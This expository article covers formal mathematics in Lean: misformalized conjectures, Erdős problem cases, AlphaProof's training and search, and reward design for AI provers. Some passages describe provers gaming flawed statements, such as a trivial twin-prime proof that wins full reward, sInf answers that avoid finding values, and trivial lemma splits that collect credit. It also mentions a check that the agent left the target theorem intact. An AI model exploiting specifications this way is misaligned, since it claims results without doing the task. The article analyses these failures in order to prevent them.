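Every definition that Mathlib lacks adds work and another chance for error. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture as an example. The conjecture equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve, and Mathlib defined elliptic curves but neither of the quantities. Formal Conjectures keeps 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its problems need and Mathlib lacked.

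A yes-or-no question needs no special format if the prover may submit a proof of either the statement or its negation. If the question asks for a number, the Lean file needs a gap for the answer as well as one for the proof. Formal Conjectures writes "What is the smallest n with property P?" like this:

```lean
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
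  sorry
```

The prover has to replace both placeholders. The first line also fixes the answer as a natural number (ℕ), so the prover can't choose the type. If someone wrote `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry` without naming a type, Lean would settle the type only after the prover filled in the answer. The prover could then answer 1, using fractions, or 0, using natural numbers, where 1 / 2 rounds down to 0.

A prover could still exploit this format by giving the answer as `sInf {n | P n}`, Mathlib's notation for the smallest n with property P. It would then only have to prove that some such n exists, without finding its value. Lean can check that an answer is correct, but a mathematician, or an AI system with the same judgement, has to decide whether it is informative.

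### A famous conjecture with a four-line proof

The kernel checks the proof but doesn't check whether the statement matches the original question. Yanahama and Sannai (2026) give the example of 3/2 in *Lean Atlas*. If the formalizer doesn't specify the kind of number, Lean takes 3 and 2 to be natural numbers and rounds the quotient down, so "3/2 = 1" has a valid proof.

Subtraction has a similar convention. A natural number cannot be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 to be 0. This can ruin a statement of the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Someone might formalize it by asking for two different primes above any given N whose difference is at most 2:

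```lean
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2 := by
  sorry
```

This looks right. Two different primes above 2 are both odd, so if they differ by at most 2, they differ by exactly 2. But the theorem has an easy proof:

```lean
  intro N
  obtain ⟨p, hNp, hp⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (N + 1)
  obtain ⟨q, hpq, hq⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (p + 1)
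  exact ⟨p, q, by omega, by omega, hp, hq, by omega, by omega⟩
```

The second line uses Mathlib's version of Euclid's theorem to get a prime p above N. The third gets another prime q above p, which may be any distance away. Since q is larger than p, Lean evaluates p − q as 0, which is at most 2. The tactic omega, which handles simple inequalities between whole numbers, checks this and the other comparisons. The proof is valid, so a prover that submits it receives the full reward for proving only that there are infinitely many primes.

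Addition avoids the problem:

```lean
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := by
  sorry
```

Division by zero causes similar trouble, because Mathlib defines x / 0 to be 0. A condition such as 1/x ≤ 1, meant to require x ≥ 1, also allows x = 0.

A missing hypothesis can make a statement false instead of trivially true. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is false without the condition that the even number is greater than 2, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A prover that may submit either a proof or a disproof would earn its reward by disproving this version, without resolving the actual conjecture.

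### The errors in Formal Conjectures

*Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are solved research problems and 2,994 are supporting statements, such as textbook facts and tests of definitions. Nearly half of all the statements come from the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. One problem often yields several statements, including special cases and variants.

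Every contribution needs approval from human reviewers who know Lean and the relevant mathematics. Mathlib maintainers and other specialists audited the general setup and the first problems before the release. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI tools. Reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean code with its source.

*Formal Conjectures* sorts the 291 misformalizations that contributors have corrected into six types, according to where the error arose. In the first three, the source stated the question accurately and explicitly, and the formalizer made the mistake. In the fourth, the source left out something a specialist would take for granted. In the last two, the source was wrong.

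| Type | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 | Erdős #1054: misplaced brackets made Lean take a limit of the true-or-false claims "f(n)/n = ∞" instead of the numbers f(n)/n |
| Semantic | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" was false for every polynomial, because Lean assigns the coefficient 0 to each power above the degree |
| Misrepresentation | 140 | Erdős #944: the Lean version fixed the set of vertices in advance, but the question is whether a suitable graph exists on any set |
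| Implicit convention | 23 | Green's problem 58: the source meant "for all sufficiently large N", but the Lean version included N = 1 |
| Reporting | 15 | Erdős #918: a later source gave a chromatic number as ℵ₀ instead of at most ℵ₀ |
| Mathematical | 1 | Erdős #728: the source omitted an upper bound |

A very small case can decide whether a formal statement is true, as in problem 58 from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem is whether, for any two sets A and B of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 members, some member of A plus some member of B must be composite. If N is 1, both sets must be {1} and the only sum is 2, which is prime, so the statement for all N ≥ 1 is false.

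Even a faithful translation of Erdős #728 would have been trivial to prove. The original problem was to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a and b both greater than εn and a + b greater than n + C log n. For any ε below 1, we can take a = b = n and make n large enough to exceed C log n. Both products then equal n!·n!, so the first divides the second. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for any C′ greater than C, which rules out a = b = n when n is large. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains, in ordinary mathematical writing, an AI-generated Lean proof in which two constants, 0 < C₁ < C₂, control the gap a + b − n.

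Writing a problem in Lean sometimes improves its statement. Erdős #978 originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. After several formalizations, the question gained the conditions that k is greater than 3, that k is not a power of two, and that no such prime power divides every value of f. If one did, the answer would trivially be no.

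Reviewers also miss errors. A later audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, four were unprovable as written, and three were weaker than intended. The sample contained no open conjectures, and 43 of its statements were tests or basic facts about definitions, nearly all of which have proofs in the collection. The error rate among open conjectures could well be higher.

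Still, it helps to write the formal statement before anyone claims a solution, because nobody can then shape it to fit the proof. After Alpöge announced his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a formal proof using the collection's existing statement confirmed it. The Lean proof that accompanied OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations also used the collection's statement, with changes only to details such as notation and imports.

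### Which version of Erdős #124?

In November 2025 Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, proved a statement of Erdős #124 from Formal Conjectures. The problem starts with several different whole numbers, called bases, each at least 3. The sum of 1/(d − 1) over all the bases d must be at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these bases, with each power of each base used at most once.

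The answer may depend on whether d⁰ = 1 counts as a power of the base d. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* states both versions in Lean. In the version that Aristotle proved, every base contributes a 1. The other version allows only powers from dᵏ upwards, where k is at least 1, and requires the bases to have no common factor. The page credits this version to a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li, and lists it as a conjecture with no solver.

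The first version is easy. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős left out a key hypothesis, so the problem followed from a known result, Brown's criterion. The criterion applies to an infinite list of positive whole numbers in increasing order, starting with 1. If no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list, each used at most once.

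To apply it, list all the powers of all the bases, and let x be one of them. For each base d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to

1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So x exceeds the sum of the smaller powers by at most 1, and the criterion applies. Without the 1s, the first number in the list is at least 3, and the argument fails at its first step.

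Aristotle therefore answered a question that Erdős did ask, but not the harder one from the 1996 paper. In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Bloom wrote that Erdős posed the easier version alone, in two fairly obscure problem collections of 1997. He said Erdős may have meant the harder version and miswrote it, but called this pure speculation. The Lean statement also contained an extra hypothesis by mistake, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, so the error did not affect the result.

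### Density, complex numbers and a confused sequence

AlphaProof Nexus encountered ambiguities of a different kind. Erdős #125 concerns the set A of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the set B of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. *Problem #125* reproduces an earlier wording, in which the question is whether A + B, the set of sums of a number in A and a number in B, has "positive density".

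Density has several meanings. For a set S of whole numbers, consider the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to S. The natural density is the limit of this fraction as N grows, if the limit exists. The lower density is the smallest value that the fraction keeps coming arbitrarily close to, and the upper density is the largest. The set of numbers whose first decimal digit is 1 has lower density 1/9 and upper density 5/9, but no natural density, because the fraction keeps swinging between roughly those two values.

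The choice of density can change a problem's difficulty. Showing that the fraction has no limit would refute the claim that A + B has positive natural density, but it would not settle whether the lower density is positive. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that their agent first found proofs for #125 and #741(i) taking density to mean natural density. The informal problems now specify lower density for #125 and upper density for #741(i), which asks whether a set can be split in two so that the sums within each part still have positive density. The agent then settled both amended versions. For #125, it proved that the lower density of A + B is zero, which also rules out a positive natural density.

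Green's problem 57 asks whether two spaces of functions on an abelian group are the same. The agent solved a version in which the functions take real values, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex values. The agent could not immediately solve that version, but a numerical search suggested a counterexample on the group with three elements. The team wrote a Lean statement that this example refutes the conjecture, and the agent proved it. The first Lean proof was also correct, but only Green could say with authority which functions he meant.

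Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini, Google's language model, to translate 492 open questions from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. Machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language is called autoformalization. People reviewed the statements that the agent went on to prove. Adamczewski later used the same 492 statements in a benchmark without checking them again.

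In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026), a mailing-list discussion of the results, Antti Karttunen found that a claimed disproof of a conjecture about sequence A379240 confused two other sequences, A376418 and A129251. The proof was valid but concerned the wrong sequence. Adamczewski explained that the models in his benchmark only try to prove or refute the Lean statement they receive, and that the fault in such cases lies in the statement.

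### What the safeguards catch

A test lemma is a simple fact that must hold if a definition is right. Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent, before trying a conjecture, to prove that each formal OEIS definition produced the first few known terms. Moreira and Stubbs (2026), in *Sequencelib*, checked terms on a much larger scale, with more than 25,000 sequence definitions and 1.6 million proven values. Such tests are good at catching off-by-one indices and wrong formulas.

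But different sequences can have the same early terms. Let a(n) be the number of primes p for which pᵖ divides n, and let b(n) be 1 if any such prime exists and 0 otherwise. The sequences agree until n = 108 = 2² × 3³, where a(n) is 2 and b(n) is 1, so either definition would pass a test of the first hundred terms. Testing a sequence's terms also doesn't check the conjecture about it, which may have a wrong quantifier or mention a second, untested sequence.

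Tests can also miss errors at indices before the sequence starts. In the mailing-list discussion, D. S. McNeil pointed to a conjecture that a certain sequence is defined for every positive n. The Lean version covered all natural numbers, and a model "disproved" it by taking n = 0. Sequencelib's tests start at the first index in the OEIS entry, so they would not check n = 0 for a sequence that starts at 1.

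An automated attempt to prove a statement's negation is well suited to finding flaws that make the statement false, such as the N = 1 case of Green's problem 58. Attempts to prove the statement itself find flaws that make it true, as in the faulty twin prime theorem, which therefore can't be disproved. Google DeepMind runs AlphaProof on Formal Conjectures to attempt both proofs and disproofs, which can reveal errors nobody suspected. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalizations.

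A failed attempt is much less informative. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 audited statements in its reported runs, although four were unprovable as written. A prover is also unlikely to expose an error that leaves the problem as hard as before, and *Formal Conjectures* describes half of the 14 faults in the audit as errors of this kind.

Translating a formal statement back into prose lets someone who doesn't read Lean compare it with the original. This caught the n = 0 case, when a language model given the formal proof and the OEIS entry wrote an explanation in ordinary language and added that the counterexample was outside the range of the original conjecture. The benchmark had counted the conjecture as disproved, and McNeil suggested a separate category for such results.

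A weakness of this method is that the translator may rely on a Lean definition's name rather than its content. One draft in Formal Conjectures defined `HasPolynomialGrowth` for groups with a condition that should have started at n = 1 but also covered n = 0, where the upper bound is usually zero. Translating this as "the group has polynomial growth" would have hidden the error. The translation therefore has to spell out each definition, and in technical subjects it may become as hard to check as the code.

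Of these safeguards, only expert review can settle what a problem's author meant, as Green did. Its main limit is the reader's attention. In Erdős #274, about dividing a group into cosets (shifted copies of subgroups), a draft used Mathlib's `Partition` for subgroups. A reader would expect from the name that the parts must together cover the group, but here Mathlib only requires that they generate it, a weaker condition. A reviewer who knows group theory but has not read the Mathlib definition could easily approve the draft.

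Yanahama and Sannai built a tool, Lean Compass, to reduce the amount of reading. It lists every project-specific definition that can affect the meaning of a chosen theorem and leaves out whatever only the theorem's proof uses, since the kernel checks the proof. For one theorem about Brownian motion, this reduced 227 items to 14. In a cryptography project with long chains of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%. The tool treats Mathlib's definitions as correct and cannot check whether the formalizer chose the right one, so it would not have caught the mistake in #274.

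### Why an easy proof is suspicious

Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any OEIS conjecture that a model settles for less than $5. The n = 0 disproof cost about $1, and the one about A379240 cost less. He thinks statements settled for more than a few dollars are probably correct, though he calls this a vague impression. It also depends on the subject, because conjectures about integer sequences mostly use elementary operations rather than long chains of definitions.

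The rule exists because a random mistake in a hard statement often makes it easy, while few faithful statements of open problems are easy. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 formal statements are wrong, and that a prover can settle 30 of the wrong ones with little compute but only 9 of the 900 correct ones. Then 30 of the first 39 solutions would be to wrong statements, even though 90% of the collection is correct.

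An easy proof does not show that the formal statement misstates the problem. Discussing Erdős #124, Bloom noted that a problem may stay open for decades because nobody has seriously tried it, and many on his site may be like this. When Buzzard remarked that interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions, James Hanson replied that no theorem rules them out, even for Fermat's Last Theorem. Low cost is most useful for deciding which statements to check first. The real-valued version of Green's problem 57 and the natural-density version of Erdős #125 came from a system that spent a few hundred dollars on each Erdős problem, and in both cases people still had to reconsider what the question meant.

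## Training a prover on Lean's verdict

Even when a formal statement is correct, a prover that can't yet prove similar statements scores 0 on every attempt and has nothing to learn from. Training therefore starts with statements the prover can at least occasionally prove or disprove, and moves to harder ones as it improves. AlphaProof was trained this way on millions of competition-style problems.

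### Proof as a game for one player

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. In AlphaProof's game, a position is Lean's current list of goals and assumptions, and a move is a tactic. Lean either carries out the tactic, which produces a new position, or rejects it. The game ends when no goals remain or the computing budget runs out.

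Each tactic subtracts one point, so a finished proof normally scores minus its number of steps. But if a tactic splits a goal into parts that need separate proofs, only the longest branch counts toward the score. For example, a split into two parts that need 6 more steps each scores better than a split into parts that need 2 and 10, because its longest branch is shorter, even though both splits leave 12 steps in total. Hubert and colleagues considered adding up the branches, which would be more natural, but preferred a rule that encourages the system to divide goals into parts of similar difficulty.

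A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides the play. For any position it gives a policy, which is a probability for each possible tactic, and a value, which is an estimate of how many steps remain. The search uses them as follows:

1. Start at the original statement and follow promising tactics down to a position that the search has not yet expanded.
2. Sample six tactics from the policy there and run them in Lean. Discard those that fail, and merge those that lead to the same position.
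3. Use the network to estimate how many steps remain.
4. Pass this estimate back up the path, so that it influences the next descent.

At a position s, step 1 picks the tactic a with the highest value of

**Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a | s)^(1/τ) · √N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)**.

Here N(s) counts visits to all tactics at position s, and N(s, a) counts visits to tactic a. Q is 0.99^(T − 1), where T is the estimated number of steps left, so it is 1 for a proof one step from completion and about 0.61 for one 50 steps away. The rest of the formula is a bonus for rarely tried tactics, which includes the policy's probability π and a small weight c(s) that grows slowly. Hubert and colleagues report in their supplement that τ is 200, which almost flattens the probabilities, so a tactic with probability 0.001 gets a bonus only about 3% smaller than one with probability 0.5. The policy therefore affects the search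 mainly by determining which tactics it considers.

If the search keeps returning to a position, it samples six more tactics there. With the published settings, this first happens after about 2,150 visits. When a goal splits into parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, which makes sense because the split is useless unless every part is proved. Unlike a chess program, which has to commit to a move, AlphaProof can return to any earlier position, so it keeps a single tree for the whole attempt.

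Half of the attempts in the main training phase are disproofs. For these, the software replaces the goal with its negation using a private axiom, (α → False) → α, which derives a statement from its own refutation. The axiom makes Lean inconsistent, since setting α to False gives a proof of False. The final check of the proof's axioms guards against its use in a finished proof.

### From one million problems to eighty million statements

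A prover needs many different statements to train on, and people had formalized far too few. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, with several translations of each problem.

The translator's training began with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalized by hand. For about 50 of them, the experts also wrote out their reasoning. Gemini used those 50 as models to write reasoning for the rest, which brought the set to about 7,000 examples. The translator then repeatedly translated problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and AlphaProof tried to prove each new version equivalent to the trusted one. Each translation proved equivalent became a training example, and the set grew to about 70,000.

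This equivalence test can accept a translation that has nothing to do with the original. Any two true statements are logically equivalent, so a prover that can prove both of them can also prove them equivalent. The team ran the test with a low-compute version of AlphaProof, which makes this error less likely, at least for hard problems.

The translator often mistranslated problems. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, experts judged its best attempt correct for 60% of 50 Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. For Olympiad combinatorics, the figure was 33.3%. If the error rate was similar across the whole dataset, tens of millions of its statements don't match the original problem.

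Mistranslating a problem does little damage in training. Suppose the problem is to show that n² > n for every whole number n greater than 1, and the translator leaves out the condition on n. The Lean statement is now false, and the prover can disprove it by trying n = 1. That disproof is valid and gives the prover practice at testing small cases. The reward depends only on the Lean statement, so a translation error doesn't make it wrong. The same error would ruin a result on an open problem, where the goal is to settle the original statement.

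Translation still took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with about 80,000 for the reinforcement learning itself. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day.

### What AlphaProof learns from

Before it gets any reward, the network trains first on about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 pairs of positions and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib. The second stage took only about 10 TPU-days, but without it the network could hardly write a legal tactic.

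In the main phase, many copies of the search try to prove or disprove statements in parallel. The software extracts every position from each successful proof or disproof, along with the tactic that worked there. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce those tactics, and moves the value estimate towards the number of steps that remained. A tenth of each training batch still comes from Mathlib. The software discards failed attempts, so AlphaProof in effect learns by imitating its own successes, and a statement it never proves or disproves has no effect on the network.

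The choice of statements therefore matters a great deal. A scheduler gives a weight of 1 to statements that are new or that the system solves only some of the time. The weight drops to 0.1 after eight attempts without success and to 0.001 after twelve successful proofs in a row. The scheduler never brings back disproved statements. The budget for an attempt starts at 250 simulations, or trips down the search tree, and each recent failure raises it by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000.

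By the end of this phase, AlphaProof had settled nearly all of its training statements. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with much larger searches.

### Training on variants of one hard problem

If a long search fails, AlphaProof can train further to solve that one problem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini first writes variants of the target in Lean, including special cases, generalizations, analogies and lemmas that a proof might need. For a theorem about all positive integers n, variants might fix n = 3 or assume that n is prime. The prompts draw on 791 examples of a problem paired with a variant, and a separate program systematically changes the assumptions and goals. Promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the target,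 are then used to generate more, in up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

A copy of the trained network then goes through the same loop of search and learning on the variants and the target together. Budgets start at 125 simulations and double with each failure. Nobody has to check whether a variant is true or relevant, because Lean's verdict on it is valid either way. Only a proof of the original statement counts as a solution, and when AlphaProof finds one, it stops work on the target and all its variants.

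Hubert and colleagues tested the method on 258 past Olympiad problems outside geometry and 189 Putnam problems:

| Method | Average computing per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Tree search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

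The table doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to learning, because the test-time training runs also used far more computing. Extending plain search from 2 minutes to 12 hours, a 360-fold increase, added 10.5 points on the Olympiad problems, or about 4 points for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the 1,000-fold increase from 12 hours to 500 days would add about 12 points. Test-time training added 14.6 points. Plain search may well stop improving at that rate before 500 days, in which case learning accounts for more of the gain, but a comparison using equal amounts of computing would be more convincing.

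The gains also varied by subject. At the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% of those in algebra, but only 20.3% of those in combinatorics.

### The 2024 Olympiad

In July 2024 the team tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which has six problems worth seven points each. They froze its main training and settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but could not finish translating Problem 5 within the first day. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate Google DeepMind system, worked on the geometry problem.

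| Problem | Subject | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | 0 |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 7 |

Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for instance, asks for all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The correct answer is the even integers. Gemini produced 500 candidate answers for each such problem, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. "All integers" is wrong, for example, because α = 1 and n = 2 give 1 + 2 = 3, which is not a multiple of 2. AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only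 7% for Problem 6.

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave full marks to every solution, for a total of 28 out of 42 points. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), this was the top of the silver-medal range. Gold started at 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. Only five contestants solved Problem 6.

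The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 in 19 seconds once it had the formal version, but each of AlphaProof's three solutions took two to three days of test-time training on many chips. No AI system was known to have reached medal level before, and the result showed that a prover trained on Lean's verdict could solve very hard problems. However, all six problems had known solutions that used familiar mathematics.

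### Rewarding whole proofs

Many later provers do without a search tree. A language model writes an entire proof, often after some reasoning in ordinary language, and Lean checks the result. To train the model, researchers sample a group of G proofs of the same statement and give each a reward r of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. They then compare each proof with its group:

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)**,

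where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the text of proofs with a positive A more likely and the text of those with a negative A less likely, within a cap on how far a single update can go. The usual version of this method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It needs no value network, because the group's average serves as the standard of comparison.

Suppose Lean accepts one proof out of eight. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted proof gets about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. If Lean accepts four of the eight, each accepted proof gets +1 and each of the others gets −1. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect than a common one.

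In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two models of 7 billion parameters in roughly this way, with groups of 24. The models can also send a draft to Lean, read the error messages and revise the proof before the final verdict. On MiniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems in Lean, one model improved by 3.2 percentage points to 70.4% and the other by 2.0 points to 78.2%, with 128 attempts allowed per problem.

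### Why hard problems give no signal

If all the proof attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so every A is 0 and the model learns nothing. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For a success rate of 1% and a group of 8, that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

| Success rate per attempt | No success in 8 | No success in 32 | No success in 1,024 |
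|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 92% | 72% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 97% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% |

Ji and colleagues note that tests of provers often allow between 32 and 1,024 attempts per problem, but training rarely uses more than 8 to 32 because of the computation required. So a prover can solve a problem in a test but fail every attempt at it in training, and learn almost nothing from it. Groups of attempts that all succeed are just as uninformative, and Ji and colleagues leave out both kinds of group.

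An open problem normally starts at the bottom of this table or below it. If the success rate were one in a million, the prover would need about 125,000 groups of eight attempts, on average, to get one success. Even that success would come too late to guide training, because the first proof that Lean accepts already solves the problem. With a reward of only 0 or 1, the prover has to learn anything useful before then from other statements, unless it also gets credit for part of a proof.

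### Other statements to learn from

The simplest remedy is to train on problems of suitable difficulty. Ji and colleagues made eight attempts at each candidate statement and kept those that the model proved one to four times. This left 3,800 statements for one model and 1,700 for the other. If a statement's true success rate is 1/8, all 24 attempts in a group fail only about 4% of the time, so nearly every group provides some signal. AlphaProof's scheduler serves a similar purpose.

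But a filter of this kind removes every open problem that the prover can't already solve. The prover doesn't train on those problems, so researchers have to hope that skills it learns on other problems carry over. This hope is reasonable, since AlphaProof's results on unseen competition problems improved throughout its main training, but it is much less clear how far such skills carry over to research.

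Test-time training uses variants of the target problem as training statements. It can work only if some variants are both easy enough to solve and close enough to the target to be useful. A special case may have a short proof that doesn't generalize, while a variant that keeps the main difficulty may be as hard as the original. Competition problems suit the method because they draw on a fixed stock of known ideas. Hubert and colleagues say that research also requires new concepts, and they leave open how well their method will work there.

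Breaking a theorem into subgoals can, in theory, help even more. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and the prover has a 25% chance of proving each one independently. It would prove all five in one attempt with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%, so a group of eight attempts would almost always fail. If each lemma is a separate training problem, a group of eight attempts at one lemma contains a success about 90% of the time. Lean can also confirm in advance that the five lemmas together imply the theorem, by checking the main argument with `sorry` in place of their proofs. Ji and colleagues mention DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which was trained with reinforcement learning, as a prover that works through subgoals.

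Choosing the lemmas is the hard part. Lean can check that they imply the theorem, but not that they are true or easier to prove than the theorem. A prover could split a conjecture into four trivial lemmas and a fifth that restates the conjecture. It would be rewarded for proving the first four but be no closer to proving the conjecture.

### Credit for individual tactics

Whole-proof rewards also don't distinguish good steps from bad ones. If a failed proof has nine good steps and one mistake, all ten get the same negative value. One way to judge a single step is to let the model continue many times from just before it and just after it, and compare how often it succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), which studies language models outside Lean, points out that if no continuation succeeds, both estimates are 0 and the step gets no credit. A separate helper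 model can make the continuations instead, but a strong helper succeeds as easily after a bad step as after a good one, and a weak helper fails from nearly any point. In one experiment, the helpers succeeded often enough to give some credit, but the models in training still failed on the hard task.

Lean reports which tactics caused errors, so it can provide credit even when no proof succeeds. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these reports in group-relative training. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all those after it score −0.1. Subtracting the group's success rate from these scores gives the tactic-level signal. Kim and Yun add this signal to the usual A, but only at the first token of each tactic, which normally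 comes from the tactic's name.

When every proof in a group fails, the usual A is 0, but these formulas still give a nonzero tactic-level signal. It penalises every tactic the model tried, but those before the first error only half as much as the rest. This provides some information, though it favours legal steps rather than useful ones. The exception is proofs that exceed Lean's 15-second time limit, which get no tactic-level penalty.

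Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 statements with groups of four, which took less than a day on four graphics processors. They tested the results on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate exercises. With 64 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model called STP-Lean solved these shares:

| Training signal | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof verdict only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
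| Tactic-level credit only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

On MiniF2F, tactic-level credit added 1.3 points to whole-proof training, or about three of the benchmark's 244 problems. The standard deviation of each result was 0.5 points. On ProofNet it added nothing at this number of attempts, but 1.2 points with 32 attempts. A second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, gained 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet. These gains are small, and STP-Lean's gain on MiniF2F disappeared when Kim and Yun applied the credit to every token of a tactic instead of the first. The model then scored 57.8%, no better than with the whole-proof verdict alone. Ji and colleagues also got no useful improvement from a more detailed reward based on Lean's feedback, although their models reason at length in ordinary language and Kim and Yun's write only Lean. Both teams report averages over benchmarks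 that their models could already partly solve, so their results are weak evidence about problems on which every attempt fails.

Kim and Yun describe a failure that shows why legal steps are a poor guide to progress. A 2019 Olympiad problem gives a function f from the integers to the integers that satisfies f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b, and asks for a proof that f is either 0 everywhere or has the form f(z) = 2z + c. Their model substituted nine pairs of specific numbers, such as a = 0 and b = 1, simplified the results and called omega, which can't reason about an unknown function. Lean reported an error at omega, so that step got the larger penalty. The substitutions got the smaller penalty because they were legal, even though they didn't help prove the result.

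A better start is to substitute only for a. Setting a = 0 gives f(f(b)) = f(0) + 2f(b) for every b, and setting a = 1 gives f(f(b + 1)) = f(2) + 2f(b). Replacing b with b + 1 in the first equation gives another expression for f(f(b + 1)), and equating the two shows that f(b + 1) − f(b) is always (f(2) − f(0))/2. The graph of f therefore lies on a straight line, and only a short calculation remains. Lean accepts both these substitutions and the nine useless ones, and in an unfinished proof both kinds would get the same score of −0.05.

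## Searching for proofs of open problems

To train a prover on Lean's error messages, researchers have to turn them into numbers, which loses most of the information. A general language model can read the messages directly. It drafts a proof, runs Lean and uses the errors to revise the proof. Its weights don't change, but the errors stay in its context and affect what it tries next.

Suppose a model trying to prove the earlier theorem that the sum of two even integers is even writes `use a` where the proof needs `use a + b`. Lean reaches the last line and reports an unsolved goal equivalent to 2a + 2b = 2a. The reward for this file is 0, but the message shows that the proposed number is missing b, and one edit fixes the proof.

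The basic agent in AlphaProof Nexus, the Google DeepMind system of Tsoukalas and colleagues, does little more than repeat this cycle:

1. It starts from a Lean file with sorry in place of the proof.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro changes the file by search and replace. Lean compiles it after each edit and returns any errors.
3. When the model stops, a checking program called SafeVerify tests whether the target theorem is intact. If it is and no sorry remains, the agent has finished. If the check fails, the agent goes back to the previous version.
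4. If some sorry remains, the model adds comments on what it has learned, and a new conversation starts from that file.

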